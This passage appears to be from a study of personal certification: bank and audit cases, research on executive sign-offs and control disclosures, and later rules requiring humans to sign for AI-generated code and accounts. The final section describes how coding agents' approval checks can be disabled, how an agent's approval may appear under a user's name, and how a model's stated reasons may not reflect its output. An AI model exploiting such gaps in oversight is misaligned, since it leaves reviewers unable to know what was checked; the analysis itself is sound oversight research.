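The heads of TSB's business areas all signed the same statement of readiness, but Abarca's had an extra paragraph in which he wrote that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it would meet its obligations. The paragraph ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include SABIS's confirmation letter, so directors saw his conclusion but not the expectations and unfinished tests behind it.

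TSB's data moved across safely, but customers could not get into their accounts. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully. After the move, returning to the Lloyds system was practically impossible.

### What he should have asked

The regulator's findings suggest that Abarca should have asked SABIS several questions, most obviously whether the remaining tests had finished and what they had shown. SABIS's letter was almost two weeks old when he signed, and he had not asked for an updated one.

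Abarca should also have asked what the subcontractors had promised. Most of their confirmations listed tasks or tests that they had not completed. Abarca knew that work was outstanding, but he relied on the subcontractors having given SABIS their confirmations and did not find out whether SABIS had examined them critically. He had reason to doubt that it had, because in February 2018 SABIS was still developing its system for managing suppliers and had acknowledged a gap in its controls.

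The last question was whether SABIS could run the new system. TSB had already moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had problems. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that some of the failures came from faults that testing had missed, such as wrong configuration settings. TSB never formally reassessed SABIS after these problems. The failures the following April came mainly from configuration, capacity and coding. Abarca could have known from the October report that a letter about successful tests was weak evidence.

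SABIS could have written the same letter on April 5 whether or not the remaining tests would succeed. The confirmations passed from subcontractors to SABIS, then to Abarca, then to the board, much like the chain of certifications behind a company's accounts. The doubts became harder to see at each step, and the board received a single confident paragraph.

Abarca had, however, been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, which shows that he was willing to refuse when he saw a reason. The regulator acknowledged that he and TSB had always intended to wait until the bank was ready, and it did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly. Better questions might not have exposed the faults in time, and the regulator concluded only that his failings had contributed to the disruption.

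It fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. That was about a tenth of his income from TSB in the last tax year before the move. TSB paid £48.65 million to two regulators, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

Abarca was fined for not investigating. The Bank of England, which includes the regulator, said his failings included not properly considering whether to look further before he assured the board.

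### Deficiencies in ordinary audits

BF Borgers was an extreme case, but inspectors also find weak work behind the signatures of ordinary audit firms. In the 2025 survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, inspectors reported at least one deficiency in 292 of 836 audits of listed companies, or 35 percent. In the United States, the PCAOB (2026) reviewed 29 audits by BDO USA, a large accounting firm, in 2025 and found serious deficiencies in 10 of them.

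The PCAOB counts a deficiency as serious if the firm did not have enough evidence to support its opinion when it issued the report. National regulators may not all use the same threshold. In one BF Borgers audit, the team tested a client's revenue only by comparing it with the previous year's figure and with the client's own computer system. At Larkfield, such a test would not reveal that Ohio had recorded January's pumps as December sales, because the company's system would contain the same error.

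A deficiency doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. Larkfield's revenue might be correct even though its auditor had done too little to know. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public reports but not the company's underlying books. All ten BF Borgers audits in the 2021 inspection were deficient, yet the inspectors listed no case where their work had led a company to correct its accounts. One BDO USA client did restate its accounts in connection with an inspection.

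The 35 percent also doesn't describe audits in general. The PCAOB chooses many audits because it thinks errors are more likely in them, and cautions that its selection is not necessarily representative. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a country has 1,000 audits. Of these, 200 are risky and 40 percent of them are deficient, while 10 percent of the other 800 are deficient. That makes 160 deficient audits, or 16 percent. If inspectors examine 160 risky audits and 40 of the others, they can expect to find 68 deficient ones:

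(160 × 0.40) + (40 × 0.10) = 68

They would report that 34 percent of the inspected audits were deficient, more than twice the true rate. Inspectors also examine only parts of each audit and can miss problems in the rest, which biases the reported rate downward.

Most deficient audits probably involve much more real work than the copied workpapers at BF Borgers. A partner may have tested a company's cash and inventory thoroughly, and been ready to refuse to sign over problems with either, but accepted a weak test of its revenue. Her signature is then close to a formality for revenue, even though careful work supports it for the other accounts.

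If BDO USA followed the rules, both a partner and a quality reviewer approved each of its ten deficient audits, so the second review failed to catch serious gaps in about a third of the audits inspected. The inspection results don't show how many gaps the reviewers caught, because the audit teams would have fixed those before the firm signed.

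## Whether certified accounts became more reliable

Researchers have studied share prices, the pattern of reported profits and the number of restatements to see whether accounts became more reliable once officers had to certify them. All of this evidence can be interpreted in more than one way, and inspectors' findings about weak audits do not answer the question either. The accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber tested reliability more directly by comparing what companies said about their internal controls with what came out later.

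### The order of June 2002

The SEC's order of June 27, 2002 applied to companies with yearly revenue above $1.2 billion. Each company's chief executive and chief financial officer had to swear that its latest reports were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. They also had to say whether they had reviewed their sworn statements with the audit committee. The SEC estimated that this would take about 25 hours, five times its later estimate for a Section 302 certification. The SEC (2002) put the number of companies at 947 and said it would post the statements on its website as they came in.

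The order gave officers an official way to refuse, and hardly any used it. Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, collected the statements of 833 companies. Officers at 816 of them followed the SEC's wording exactly, and 12 companies made a formal error, such as supplying only one signature. Officers at the other five explained why they could not certify.

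Because companies filed on different days, researchers could check whether a company's shares moved on the day its officers certified its accounts under oath. The usual method is an event study. Researchers use several months of earlier prices to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract the expected movement on that day from the actual movement. They call the difference the abnormal return.

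Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. On the day its officers certify, the market rises 1 percent and the shares rise 2 percent:

2.0% − (1.2 × 1.0%) = 0.8%

An abnormal return of 0.8 percent at one company means little, because the company may have won a contract that morning. Researchers therefore average abnormal returns over many companies, hoping that unrelated news will cancel out.

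### Whether investors reacted

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies whose statements were due on August 14. They found no market reaction when officers certified, and none on August 15 at the companies that had missed the deadline. Haslem's explanation, quoted in a university news release (Yeager 2007, *FSU researcher*), was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

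Griffin (2003) disagreed, in a letter to the SEC enclosing a study he had written with David Lont. They measured how far each share price moved, regardless of direction, and found larger movements than in earlier years when the SEC issued its order, when Congress passed the Act and when companies first certified. They also criticized the method behind Bhattacharya and colleagues' null result. It compared each day's movement with an average that included the days around certification, which makes an unusual day look more ordinary, and it didn't allow for earnings announcements at about the same time. Larger movements are not a sign of trust, though, and Griffin himself thought investors were uncertain about what the new rules would cost.

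*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that shares rose on average when officers certified by the deadline. The gap between the prices at which dealers would buy and sell the shares also narrowed, which suggests that dealers worried less about trading with better-informed investors. The rise was larger at companies that were under investigation, had aggressive policies for recording revenue, or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

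Bai and colleagues also found a rise, but only among companies that used the SEC's exact wording. They had only five companies that refused to certify for comparison. Those five did slightly better on average than the companies that certified, but five are too few to show whether investors rewarded the oath.

The most careful of these studies, Hirtle's *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2003), covers only banks. Hirtle reasoned that outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so an oath might reveal more about a bank than about a manufacturer. All the banks under the order certified. In the paper's 2005 revision, which covers 40 of them, shares rose only 0.2 to 0.3 percent on the day of certification, which was not statistically significant. But the first two banks to certify, North Fork and Hibernia, gained more than 2 percent on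 July 31, and banks that had not yet certified also rose that day. Hirtle took this to mean that investors now expected the others to follow. The July 31 rise and the rise on each bank's own certification day together total 0.85 to 1 percent, or about $90 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

The total depends on crediting the July 31 rise to certification, but the Act had become law only the day before and could also explain the rise. Hirtle's best answer is a comparison with the next 25 largest banks, which the Act covered but the order did not. Their shares did not move unusually on the same days. Many banks filed their quarterly reports and oaths on the same day, but the 15 that filed them on separate days had similar gains. Even so, the result is somewhat fragile. In Hirtle's first version, the rise on the day of certification was statistically significant and the July 31 rise among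 the other banks was not. The later findings were the reverse.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The oath may have reassured investors about a minority of companies and added nothing to what they knew about the others. Chang and colleagues found the largest gains at companies that investors had reason to doubt, and Hirtle found larger gains at banks that were harder to judge from outside. A study of the average gain could easily miss such an effect. If 50 of 688 companies had gained 2 percent each and the rest nothing, the average gain would have been about 0.15 percent, which is less than shares move on an ordinary day.

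An event study cannot show whether investors were right to be reassured, because it measures what they came to believe, and they saw only the signed statement. HealthSouth's chief executive and chief financial officer swore to its 2001 accounts on August 14, and investors could not tell their oath from an honest one. A lack of reaction is also hard to interpret, because investors may have already trusted the accounts, fully expected the oath, or thought it worthless.

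### Accounts before and after the Act

Other researchers looked for signs of manipulation in the accounts instead of studying investors. Mastrolia (2009), in *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?*, tested whether abnormal accruals in quarterly reports shrank after officers began to certify the reports. Abnormal accruals are the part of a company's accruals that its business does not seem to explain. Quarterly reports suit this test because officers certify them but auditors do not audit them, and the Section 404 report on controls is annual.

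Abnormal accruals shrank at companies that had managed their earnings most aggressively before the Act, and grew at companies that had done so least. Mastrolia suggests that certification may restrain the worst offenders. However, the same pattern could arise by chance, through regression to the mean. If abnormal accruals vary at random, a company classified as aggressive because of an unusually high year will probably have lower accruals the next year, and a company picked for an unusually low year will probably have higher ones. The increase at the least aggressive companies makes chance a more likely explanation than it would be if accruals had only fallen at the aggressive ones.

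A later paper, *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts* (Mastrolia, 2010), found that fewer companies narrowly reached analysts' forecasts in the second, third and fourth quarters. Managers whose earnings are a cent short of the forecast have an obvious motive to inflate them, so the drop suggests less manipulation. But a legal settlement in 2003 also changed how Wall Street banks managed their analysts, which could have altered the forecasts.

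Nearly all the American research has trouble isolating the effect of certification. Every public company had to certify from the end of August 2002, so researchers have no uncertified companies to compare them with. Other changes came at about the same time. Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies that same week, and its clients had to find new auditors who would look at their books afresh. The other audit firms had just seen the damage a failed audit could do to an auditor, which gave them reason to be more careful. Audit firms began registering with the PCAOB in 2003, and its inspections followed. Section 404 took effect for larger companies in November 2004. If accounts improved between 2001 and 2005, any of these changes could be the reason.

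The effect of Section 404 is the easiest to separate from that of certification, because Section 404 started later and exempted small companies at first. But the officers who sign the Section 302 certification must also evaluate the company's controls, and after 2004 they could rely on the testing that Section 404 required. So a certificate from 2006 may rest on better evidence than one from 2003, even though the officer's duty to sign is the same.

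### The missing small losses

The best-known sign of improvement is a change in how many companies narrowly avoid reporting a loss. If nobody manipulated profits, about as many companies should report a tiny loss as a tiny profit. For decades, far fewer reported tiny losses, which suggests that managers facing a small loss adjusted their results to show a profit. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that this gap closed soon after the Act and had not reopened.

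Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, think the dotcom boom partly explains the timing. In the late 1990s, many companies with almost no sales joined the stock market. They made losses, but investors valued them so highly that the losses were tiny relative to their market value. These companies filled the gap just below zero without any company reporting more honestly.

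When the researchers left out companies with sales below $2 million, the gap narrowed gradually instead of closing in 2002. In 1991, 68 percent of the expected small losses were missing. By 2000, two years before the Act, only 7 percent were. The figure rose to 41 percent in 2002, fell to 19 percent in 2003 and was 41 percent again in 2010. If the Act had ended the practice, there should have been a clearer change in 2002. Chardonnens and colleagues suspect that changes at the New York Stock Exchange mattered more, because from 1995 a company could keep its listing despite losses if it was large enough.

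*Reexamination of earnings management before and after SOX* (Kerstein and Rai, 2018) points to another influence that researchers had neglected: two accounting bulletins that SEC staff issued in 1999. Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024) found that the gap in Europe changed little after the European Union passed its own audit reforms in 2006.

### Quarterly and annual figures

American company officers certify both quarterly and annual reports, but auditors audit only the annual ones and give the quarterly ones a lighter review. If the officers' certification made accounts more reliable, both kinds of report should have improved, whereas any improvement due to auditors should have been greater in the annual reports.

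Annual reports did improve more than quarterly ones. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) follows American companies from 1980 to 2020. After the Act, the shortage of small losses disappeared from annual results, but in quarterly results it only shrank, and it lasted until 2013. *Do Quarterly and Annual Financial Statements Reflect Similar Financial Statement Error*, which uses a different measure, reports that annual accounts already contained less error than quarterly ones before the Act, and that the gap then grew. Its further tests linked the change to closer oversight of auditors, not to managers' incentives.

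India's Companies Act of 2013 made officers certify annual results but not quarterly ones. Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, compared the profits of 4,128 companies in the two years before and after the change, looking for signs that managers had rounded them up. A manager with a profit of 398 million rupees may be tempted to find another 2 million and report 400 million. If many do this, too many profits will have a zero as their second digit and too few will have a nine. Benford's law, a formula for how often each digit appears in many kinds of natural data, predicts that about 12 percent of second digits will be zeros and 8.5 percent will be nines.

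Annual profits differed from these shares by a statistically significant amount before the Act but not after it. Quarterly profits showed no improvement. Shette and Kuntluru credit certification for the annual improvement and recommend extending it to quarterly results.

A difference in auditing weakens the comparison, because Indian auditors audit the annual accounts but not the quarterly ones. The 2013 Act also changed the rules for auditors, including by making companies replace them periodically. In addition, a result that is statistically significant before a law and insignificant after it may have changed very little, if it only just crossed the threshold.

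Shette and Kuntluru recommend that officers certify quarterly results. American officers already do, but American quarterly results still improved less than annual ones. In both countries, the accounts that auditors examine improved more, whether or not officers signed the others. This suggests that auditors, rather than signatures, were the main cause. Signing may still have had a smaller effect, because American quarterly results also improved somewhat.

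### Changing the business to suit the accounts

In a 2008 study, Cohen, Dey and Lys found that after the Act, American companies managed their earnings less through accruals and more by changing their actual operations. Even a real drop in accounting manipulation may therefore overstate the gain in reliability.

Larkfield could reach its December target by understating what it will owe on warranties, which would make its accounts false. It could also offer customers 15 percent off any pump that ships before New Year's Eve, or delay a machine repair until January. These choices raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, and may cost shareholders more than a false accrual would. But the accounts would still accurately record the company's sales and repair spending, so Larkfield's officers could usually certify them with a clear conscience. Certification may have pushed some managers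 to replace false accounting, which auditors can detect, with decisions like these, which no check of the accounts would catch.

### Counting restatements

A restatement is at least an admitted error. PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that around 3 percent of companies a year issued "Big R" restatements, which withdraw accounts that investors can no longer rely on, from 2005 to 2024. Smaller corrections, known as "little r" restatements, are more common. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, counted 1,352 "Big R" and 4,441 "little r" restatements from 2013 to 2022, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

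*Financial restatements report*, published in May 2026 by the compliance software company Ideagen, counts 391 restatements in 2025, down from 477 in 2024. Only 2020 had fewer in the 20 years of data. But the largest companies made 25.5 percent of the restatements, their highest share since 2019, and foreign companies listed in the United States made 52, their highest number since 2007.

Restatement totals can change for reasons unrelated to how careful officers are. In 2021 more than 1,000 restatements came from shell companies that raise money to buy another business. SEC staff had published a statement that year on how to account for the warrants these companies issue, which are rights to buy shares later. Many of the companies had accounted for their warrants differently and had to correct their accounts. In 2025 such companies made only 13 restatements, because there were far fewer of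 them and the warrant problem was over.

The larger difficulty is that a restatement requires somebody to find an error and admit it, so errors that nobody looks for never appear in the figures. An 18 percent fall in restatements in a year could mean that companies made fewer errors, that they found fewer, or that more managers persuaded themselves an error was too small to correct.

Changes of auditor suggest that restatements depend a good deal on whether someone finds the errors. On average, 29 percent of companies that made a "Big R" restatement had changed auditors in the year before, compared with 11 percent of companies in general. A new auditor has no earlier opinion to defend and will ask questions the old one had stopped asking. Troubled companies may also lose their auditors more often, so the new auditor may not be why the error was found. But if it is, some companies that kept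 their old auditors have errors that nobody has found.

### What companies had said about their controls

Rice and Weber (2012) avoid part of this problem in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* by starting with companies that certainly had errors. They selected companies that had restated their accounts and whose mistakes they could link to weaknesses in internal controls. They then checked whether the Section 404 reports issued with the original, faulty accounts had disclosed those weaknesses.

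At Larkfield, Rice and Weber would start from the $12 million of pump sales that the Ohio office recorded too early. The restatement would show that Ohio could record a sale without a shipping slip. They would then look up the report that Larkfield published before anyone found the error. That report should have disclosed a material weakness, because the gap already existed.

Only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. Most of the others, along with their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective. That share fell over the years, so experience with the rules did not make the warnings more reliable.

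These were Section 404 reports, but the result also bears on the officers' certificates, which cover the disclosure of material weaknesses to the auditors and the audit committee. In about two-thirds of the cases, then, the officers either did not know of the weakness, told the auditors and everyone agreed to classify it as less serious, or kept it to themselves.

### Reconciling the two studies

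Rice and Weber returned to the subject in 2015 with Biyu Wu. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a press release on the new study, gives figures for 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010:

| When the company acknowledged weak controls | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the restatement | 134 | 20% |
| Only when it restated | 314 | 48% |
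| Not even then | 211 | 32% |

At first sight the record had become much worse, since 20 percent is well below 32.4 percent. But the two figures have different denominators. The 2012 study included only companies with identifiable control weaknesses, while the 2015 study included companies that never acknowledged any. Some of those 211 may have had sound controls and made an honest mistake, such as misreading a difficult accounting rule. Leaving them out gives a fairer comparison:

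134 ÷ (134 + 314) = 30%

This is close to the earlier result. The remaining difference may come from the years covered, because the share of companies reporting in time was falling. If all 211 had weak controls, the true figure for the 659 companies would be 20 percent, and if none did, it would be 30 percent.

Rice and Weber studied only companies that restated their accounts, so, as they point out, neither figure describes all companies with weak controls. Their sample would exclude a company that found a weakness, disclosed it and fixed it before anything went wrong, even though that would be the rules' clearest success.

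An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 companies have a material weakness, and 60 of them report it. Reporting leads most of these to repair the weakness, so only 6 of the 60 later restate. Of the 40 that do not report it, 14 restate. Researchers who look only at the 20 restatements will find that 6 of the companies, or 30 percent, had given a warning, even though 60 percent of all companies with a weakness had reported it.

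The real figure for all companies with weak controls could therefore be considerably better than 30 percent. But investors in the companies that restated usually got the warning too late for it to help. Those companies' officers and auditors had both vouched for the controls that failed.

### Companies that gave a warning fared worse

Rice, Weber and Wu wanted to know what happened to companies that had failed to report a weakness. One would expect regulators, shareholders and boards to treat them more harshly, since they had broken the reporting rules as well as publishing wrong accounts. The researchers found no sign of this. After a restatement, companies that had given a warning generally did worse than those that had not:

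| What happened | How much more likely after an early warning |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5–10% |
| Replacement of top management | 15–26% |
| Change of auditor | 6–9% |

The researchers allowed for the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how far the share price fell when the company announced it. The pattern held when they looked only at cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. Weber said he was mildly surprised that silent companies escaped punishment and much more surprised that candid ones were penalized.

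The study's explanation is that admitting a weakness makes it hard to plead ignorance later. If Larkfield reports in February that Ohio can record sales without slips, and in March has to withdraw $12 million of such sales, its chief executive cannot say that nobody told her. The SEC also has an easier case to bring. The study suggests that pleading ignorance still worked best for executives who had disclosed nothing.

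Other explanations are possible. Rice and Weber's earlier work found that companies in poor financial health were more likely to report their weaknesses, and such companies are also more likely to dismiss managers and attract lawsuits. The researchers could control only for differences they could measure. Every company in the study had also restated its accounts, so those that gave a warning had known about a problem and failed to deal with it in time. That is a fair reason for a board to replace managers.

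The result also doesn't mean that officers are better off keeping quiet. The penalties in the study came after a restatement, and repairing a weakness makes a restatement less likely. In the example of 100 invented companies, 6 gave a warning and restated, and 14 said nothing and restated. If shareholders sued 3 of the 6 and 6 of the 14, then among companies that restated, those that had given a warning would be sued more often, 50 percent against 43 percent. But of all the companies that reported a weakness, only 3 in 60 (5 percent) would be sued, compared with 6 in 40 (15 percent) of those that stayed silent.

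Nobody knows whether the real numbers work out this way, because researchers cannot count weaknesses that companies never reported and that never led to a restatement. An executive deciding whether to disclose a problem can see what happened to people who admitted a weakness and then had to restate their accounts, but she is much less likely to notice the companies that avoided trouble by fixing their weaknesses.

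### Ignorance or concealment

Rice and Weber looked at which companies reported their weaknesses in time. They were looking for clues to whether officers had mostly failed to find the weaknesses or had found them and kept quiet. Better checking would have helped if officers were missing weaknesses, but it would have changed little if they were keeping quiet and had no stronger reason to speak up.

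Some of the differences between companies suggest that weaknesses went unreported because nobody had noticed them. Companies were more likely to report a weakness when their auditors had put in more effort, which makes sense if closer checking finds weaknesses that would otherwise be missed. Companies with a record of control problems also reported weaknesses more often, perhaps because their staff and auditors knew where to look.

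Other differences are hard to explain without some reluctance to disclose weaknesses. Companies that needed to raise money from outside investors were less likely to report a weakness, although needing money does not make a faulty control harder to find. These companies also had the most to lose from reporting one. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were also less likely to report a weakness, and their auditors might not have wanted to risk losing that work.

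Several of the findings fit both explanations. Companies with new managers or a new auditor reported weaknesses more often, either because newcomers looked more carefully or because they could blame their predecessors. Large companies and clients of the biggest audit firms reported weaknesses less often, although they should have had the most resources for finding them. They may have had more reason to hide weaknesses, or their size may have made each one look too small to count as material. Rice and Weber acknowledge that the result for the biggest audit firms is particularly uncertain, because auditors also influence which companies restate.

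That 314 companies acknowledged weak controls only when they restated does not settle whether they knew about the weaknesses earlier. Once a company finds an error, it can usually identify the control that should have prevented it. If Larkfield's accountants find $12 million of pumps recorded in the wrong year, they will soon discover that Ohio never required a shipping slip. Before the error came to light, they would have discovered this only if somebody had thought to test Ohio.

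Rice and Weber conclude that incentives affect both whether companies detect weaknesses and whether they disclose them. The two are hard to separate. A chief financial officer whose company is about to sell new shares may not hide anything, but she may not ask for more tests of an Ohio office that month, or may accept the controller's view that the problem there is minor. She can then truthfully say that she knew of no material weakness, but her signature would still be a formality if nothing in that office's records could have reached her before she signed.

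SEC officials have complained that companies too often disclose weak controls only when they restate their accounts. Global Compliance News, a site for corporate lawyers, warns companies not to treat the 2015 study as advice. If the SEC found that a company had deliberately hidden a known weakness, it would probably act against the individuals responsible, including any audit committee members who knew of the decision. Because that threat applies only to officers who know about a weakness, it gives the others no reason to look for one.

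## Rules that require a person to sign for AI-generated work

An officer who signs a corporate certificate can be safer if she never checks what she is certifying. People who write rules for AI-generated work face the same problem. It helps to compare their rules by what the signer attests to, what she has seen, whether she can refuse to sign, and what happens if her statement is false.

### The Linux kernel

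The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Developers contribute by sending patches, or proposed code changes, which the maintainers of each part of the kernel accept or reject. Every patch needs a line that begins "Signed-off-by" followed by the contributor's name. By adding this line, she certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that she wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's license.

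At a Linux kernel maintainers' meeting in late 2025, the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a documented consensus on AI and offered to write it down without committing to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, bars AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line because only humans can legally make that certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the license, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility. The version released with Linux kernel 7.0 also asks contributors to name the AI tool and model on an "Assisted-by" line.

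The Certificate of Origin covers where code came from and who may use it, not whether it works. So the statement a contributor certifies may be true even if she broke the policy by signing for an agent's patch without reading it.

The rule is stronger in practice than this suggests, because maintainers can question the signer. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tell contributors not to submit anything they cannot understand and defend. A maintainer with doubts may ask for a more detailed explanation, to check that the contributor knows how the code works. The SEC, by contrast, accepts the certificate of Larkfield's chief executive without asking her how Ohio books its sales. A contributor could have the AI answer the maintainer's question, but she would at least have to read the question and the answer.

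She also sees more than a chief executive does, because she has the whole patch in front of her, while Larkfield's officers see totals from fifteen departments. Under the policy, AI assistants that look for bugs should try to reproduce a bug before reporting it, check that the fix works, state what they could not test, and never send anything directly to the maintainers. If an assistant reports that it could not run the fix, the contributor has an obvious reason to hold the patch back.

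A volunteer who cannot defend a patch can easily decide not to send it, but an employee whose company wants the patch accepted may find that harder. If she sends it anyway, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. Rejection is a much lighter penalty than the 20 years in prison that Section 906 allows, but it is quick, and the maintainer doesn't have to prove what she knew.

### Approval on coding platforms

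Most companies rely on platforms such as GitHub rather than on kernel maintainers who question their engineers. On these platforms, a developer or an AI agent proposes a change in a "pull request", another developer may approve it, and someone then merges it into the main code.

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied the published documentation of four AI coding agents as it stood on August 16, 2026, along with seven providers' terms of service. They examined 18 points at which someone might check an agent's work. At 15 of these, the software will not proceed until the check has happened. But providers describe 13 of these 15 checks as ones users can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass.

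The count of 15 includes four checks that apply only in particular operating modes. The two checks without a documented switch are narrow. GitHub's agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and Devin, Cognition's agent, asks the user before it deploys software on its hosting service.

The four agents treat the merge, the step most like signing, quite differently:

| Agent | What stands between its code and the merge |
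|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | A person must review and merge the agent's draft |
| Devin | Advice that a person should review it |
| Cursor | The agent can approve changes below a risk level that the user has set |
| Claude Code | Advice to review it; in "auto mode", a second AI model blocks the merge of a pull request that no human has approved, until a person retries it |

A company can also require a second developer to approve any merge. The provider does not say whether this check is on by default, but Farrag and Saber infer that it is off. They had to infer the default setting for nine of the 15 checks, so a company that buys one of these tools may not know which checks are on.

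Even a compulsory check may require very little. GitHub can run automated jobs on new code, some of which have access to passwords and other secrets. When GitHub's coding agent proposes code, a person has to click a button before those jobs run. Farrag and Saber point out that the click works whether or not the person has read the code. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement, which remains the default. It protects against security risks but slows down testing, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

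### What an approval records

A GitHub approval doesn't state what the approver checked, so it is hard to call the approval false. Farrag and Saber found that the audit log, which GitHub keeps for 180 days, records that someone submitted a review. According to the documentation, the log doesn't show what the reviewer examined or whether she approved the change or only commented on it.

They conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who endorsed a change or on what basis. The claim about who endorsed it is too strong, since a pull request's page normally shows who approved it. The claim about the basis holds up better, since neither the page nor the log shows whether the approver read the code, unless she left comments.

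This gap existed before AI agents, since simple bots already approved changes under fixed rules, such as approving any change from a particular account. Farrag and Saber consider it new for software to assess the change itself and then issue an approval that the documented record does not distinguish from a person's. In Cursor, an agent can rate the risk of a change and approve it if the risk is low enough. It withholds approval if another AI reviewer has found problems that need a person, and Cursor cautions in its documentation that the product does not replace a full code review. The agent may run under the account of the user who set it up, so its approval might appear under that person's name. At BF Borgers, one employee could enter three people's sign-offs because he had their usernames. A company using such an agent could end up with a similar record without anyone intending to deceive.

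On September 1, GitHub introduced a similar option that lets administrators count its AI reviewer's approvals toward the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Like a human's approval, the AI's approval lapses if somebody adds code afterward. A company that requires one approval and turns the feature on can meet its own rule without a second person looking at the change.

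The providers' terms still make the customer responsible. Cursor's terms require customers to evaluate any suggestion they use, although Cursor also sells a product that does the evaluating. Customers can delegate the evaluation to that product and remain responsible for it. But the customer is usually a company, and the terms do not mention the engineer who approved the change. Whether she is penalized for a careless approval depends on her employer.

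The terms also differ between customers in ways that are hard to explain. GitHub requires individual users to review, test and validate what its AI produces. Farrag and Saber found no express duty to do so in the three documents they checked for GitHub's volume-license customers, who probably run the most agents. Those customers may still have the duty under general law.

All this describes documentation, and companies may be stricter or laxer in practice. Claims about what documentation leaves out are also easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber first made eight such claims, and later readers of the same pages refuted five. Their main claim, that no documented record shows whether anyone carried out the check the terms require, could be wrong in the same way, although two people have now read the tools' documentation in full to check it.

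They also cite a study of real projects that fits their conclusion. Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 pull requests by AI agents, taken from a set that people had reviewed. Of those merged, 15.4 percent showed explicit involvement by a reviewer, and 5.5 percent showed no visible interaction. These figures capture only visible signs of checking, since a reviewer may read carefully and leave no comment.

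### Whether Amazon added a senior sign-off

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies this. If the report is accurate, it would be a prominent case of a company responding to AI errors by adding a required sign-off.

Amazon's retail website had just suffered four serious incidents in a week, including one in which customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) recounts a newspaper report that Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the site's technology, had emailed staff about new limits on how engineers use AI, including senior sign-off.

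Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. According to Amazon, none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

Internal documents suggest that managers were more worried about AI than this implies. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a document for the weekly operations meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Treadwell also wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that this was a temporary 90-day policy covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers.

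These accounts are compatible if the extra checks applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI had helped. It remains unconfirmed whether AI-assisted work required its own sign-off. The reports also do not describe what a senior engineer would have had to examine before signing off.

### Accounts that a model helped to write

Officers of public companies sign the same Section 302 certification whether an employee or an AI model prepared the figures. Some finance departments now let models propose journal entries (the records that put transactions into the accounts) or draft explanations of why a figure changed.

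Sampath (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the Number* that an officer's reasonable basis for signing is weaker when a model proposes the figure. When employees prepared it, the officer relied on a chain of people who could each explain their judgment. A model leaves a gap in that chain, because an auditor cannot question it as she would a controller and a court cannot make it testify.

Suppose a model generates a proposed entry setting aside $900,000 for Larkfield's warranty claims. If a staff accountant had made the estimate, they could tell the controller that returns of one new pump had doubled. The model can generate reasons too, but they may not be what produced the number. A busy controller might approve the entry because it looks like last quarter's, and the chief executive would then certify a figure that nobody at Larkfield had worked out.

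Sampath, a manager at a large consulting firm that advises companies on such systems, describes a client whose software automatically approved payments that met set thresholds. Every payment passed, but the underlying data was wrong, and the client overpaid some vendors and underpaid others. An officer who asked why she could rely on those payments would have learned that an automated control had approved them, but the control had tested only whether each payment met the thresholds.

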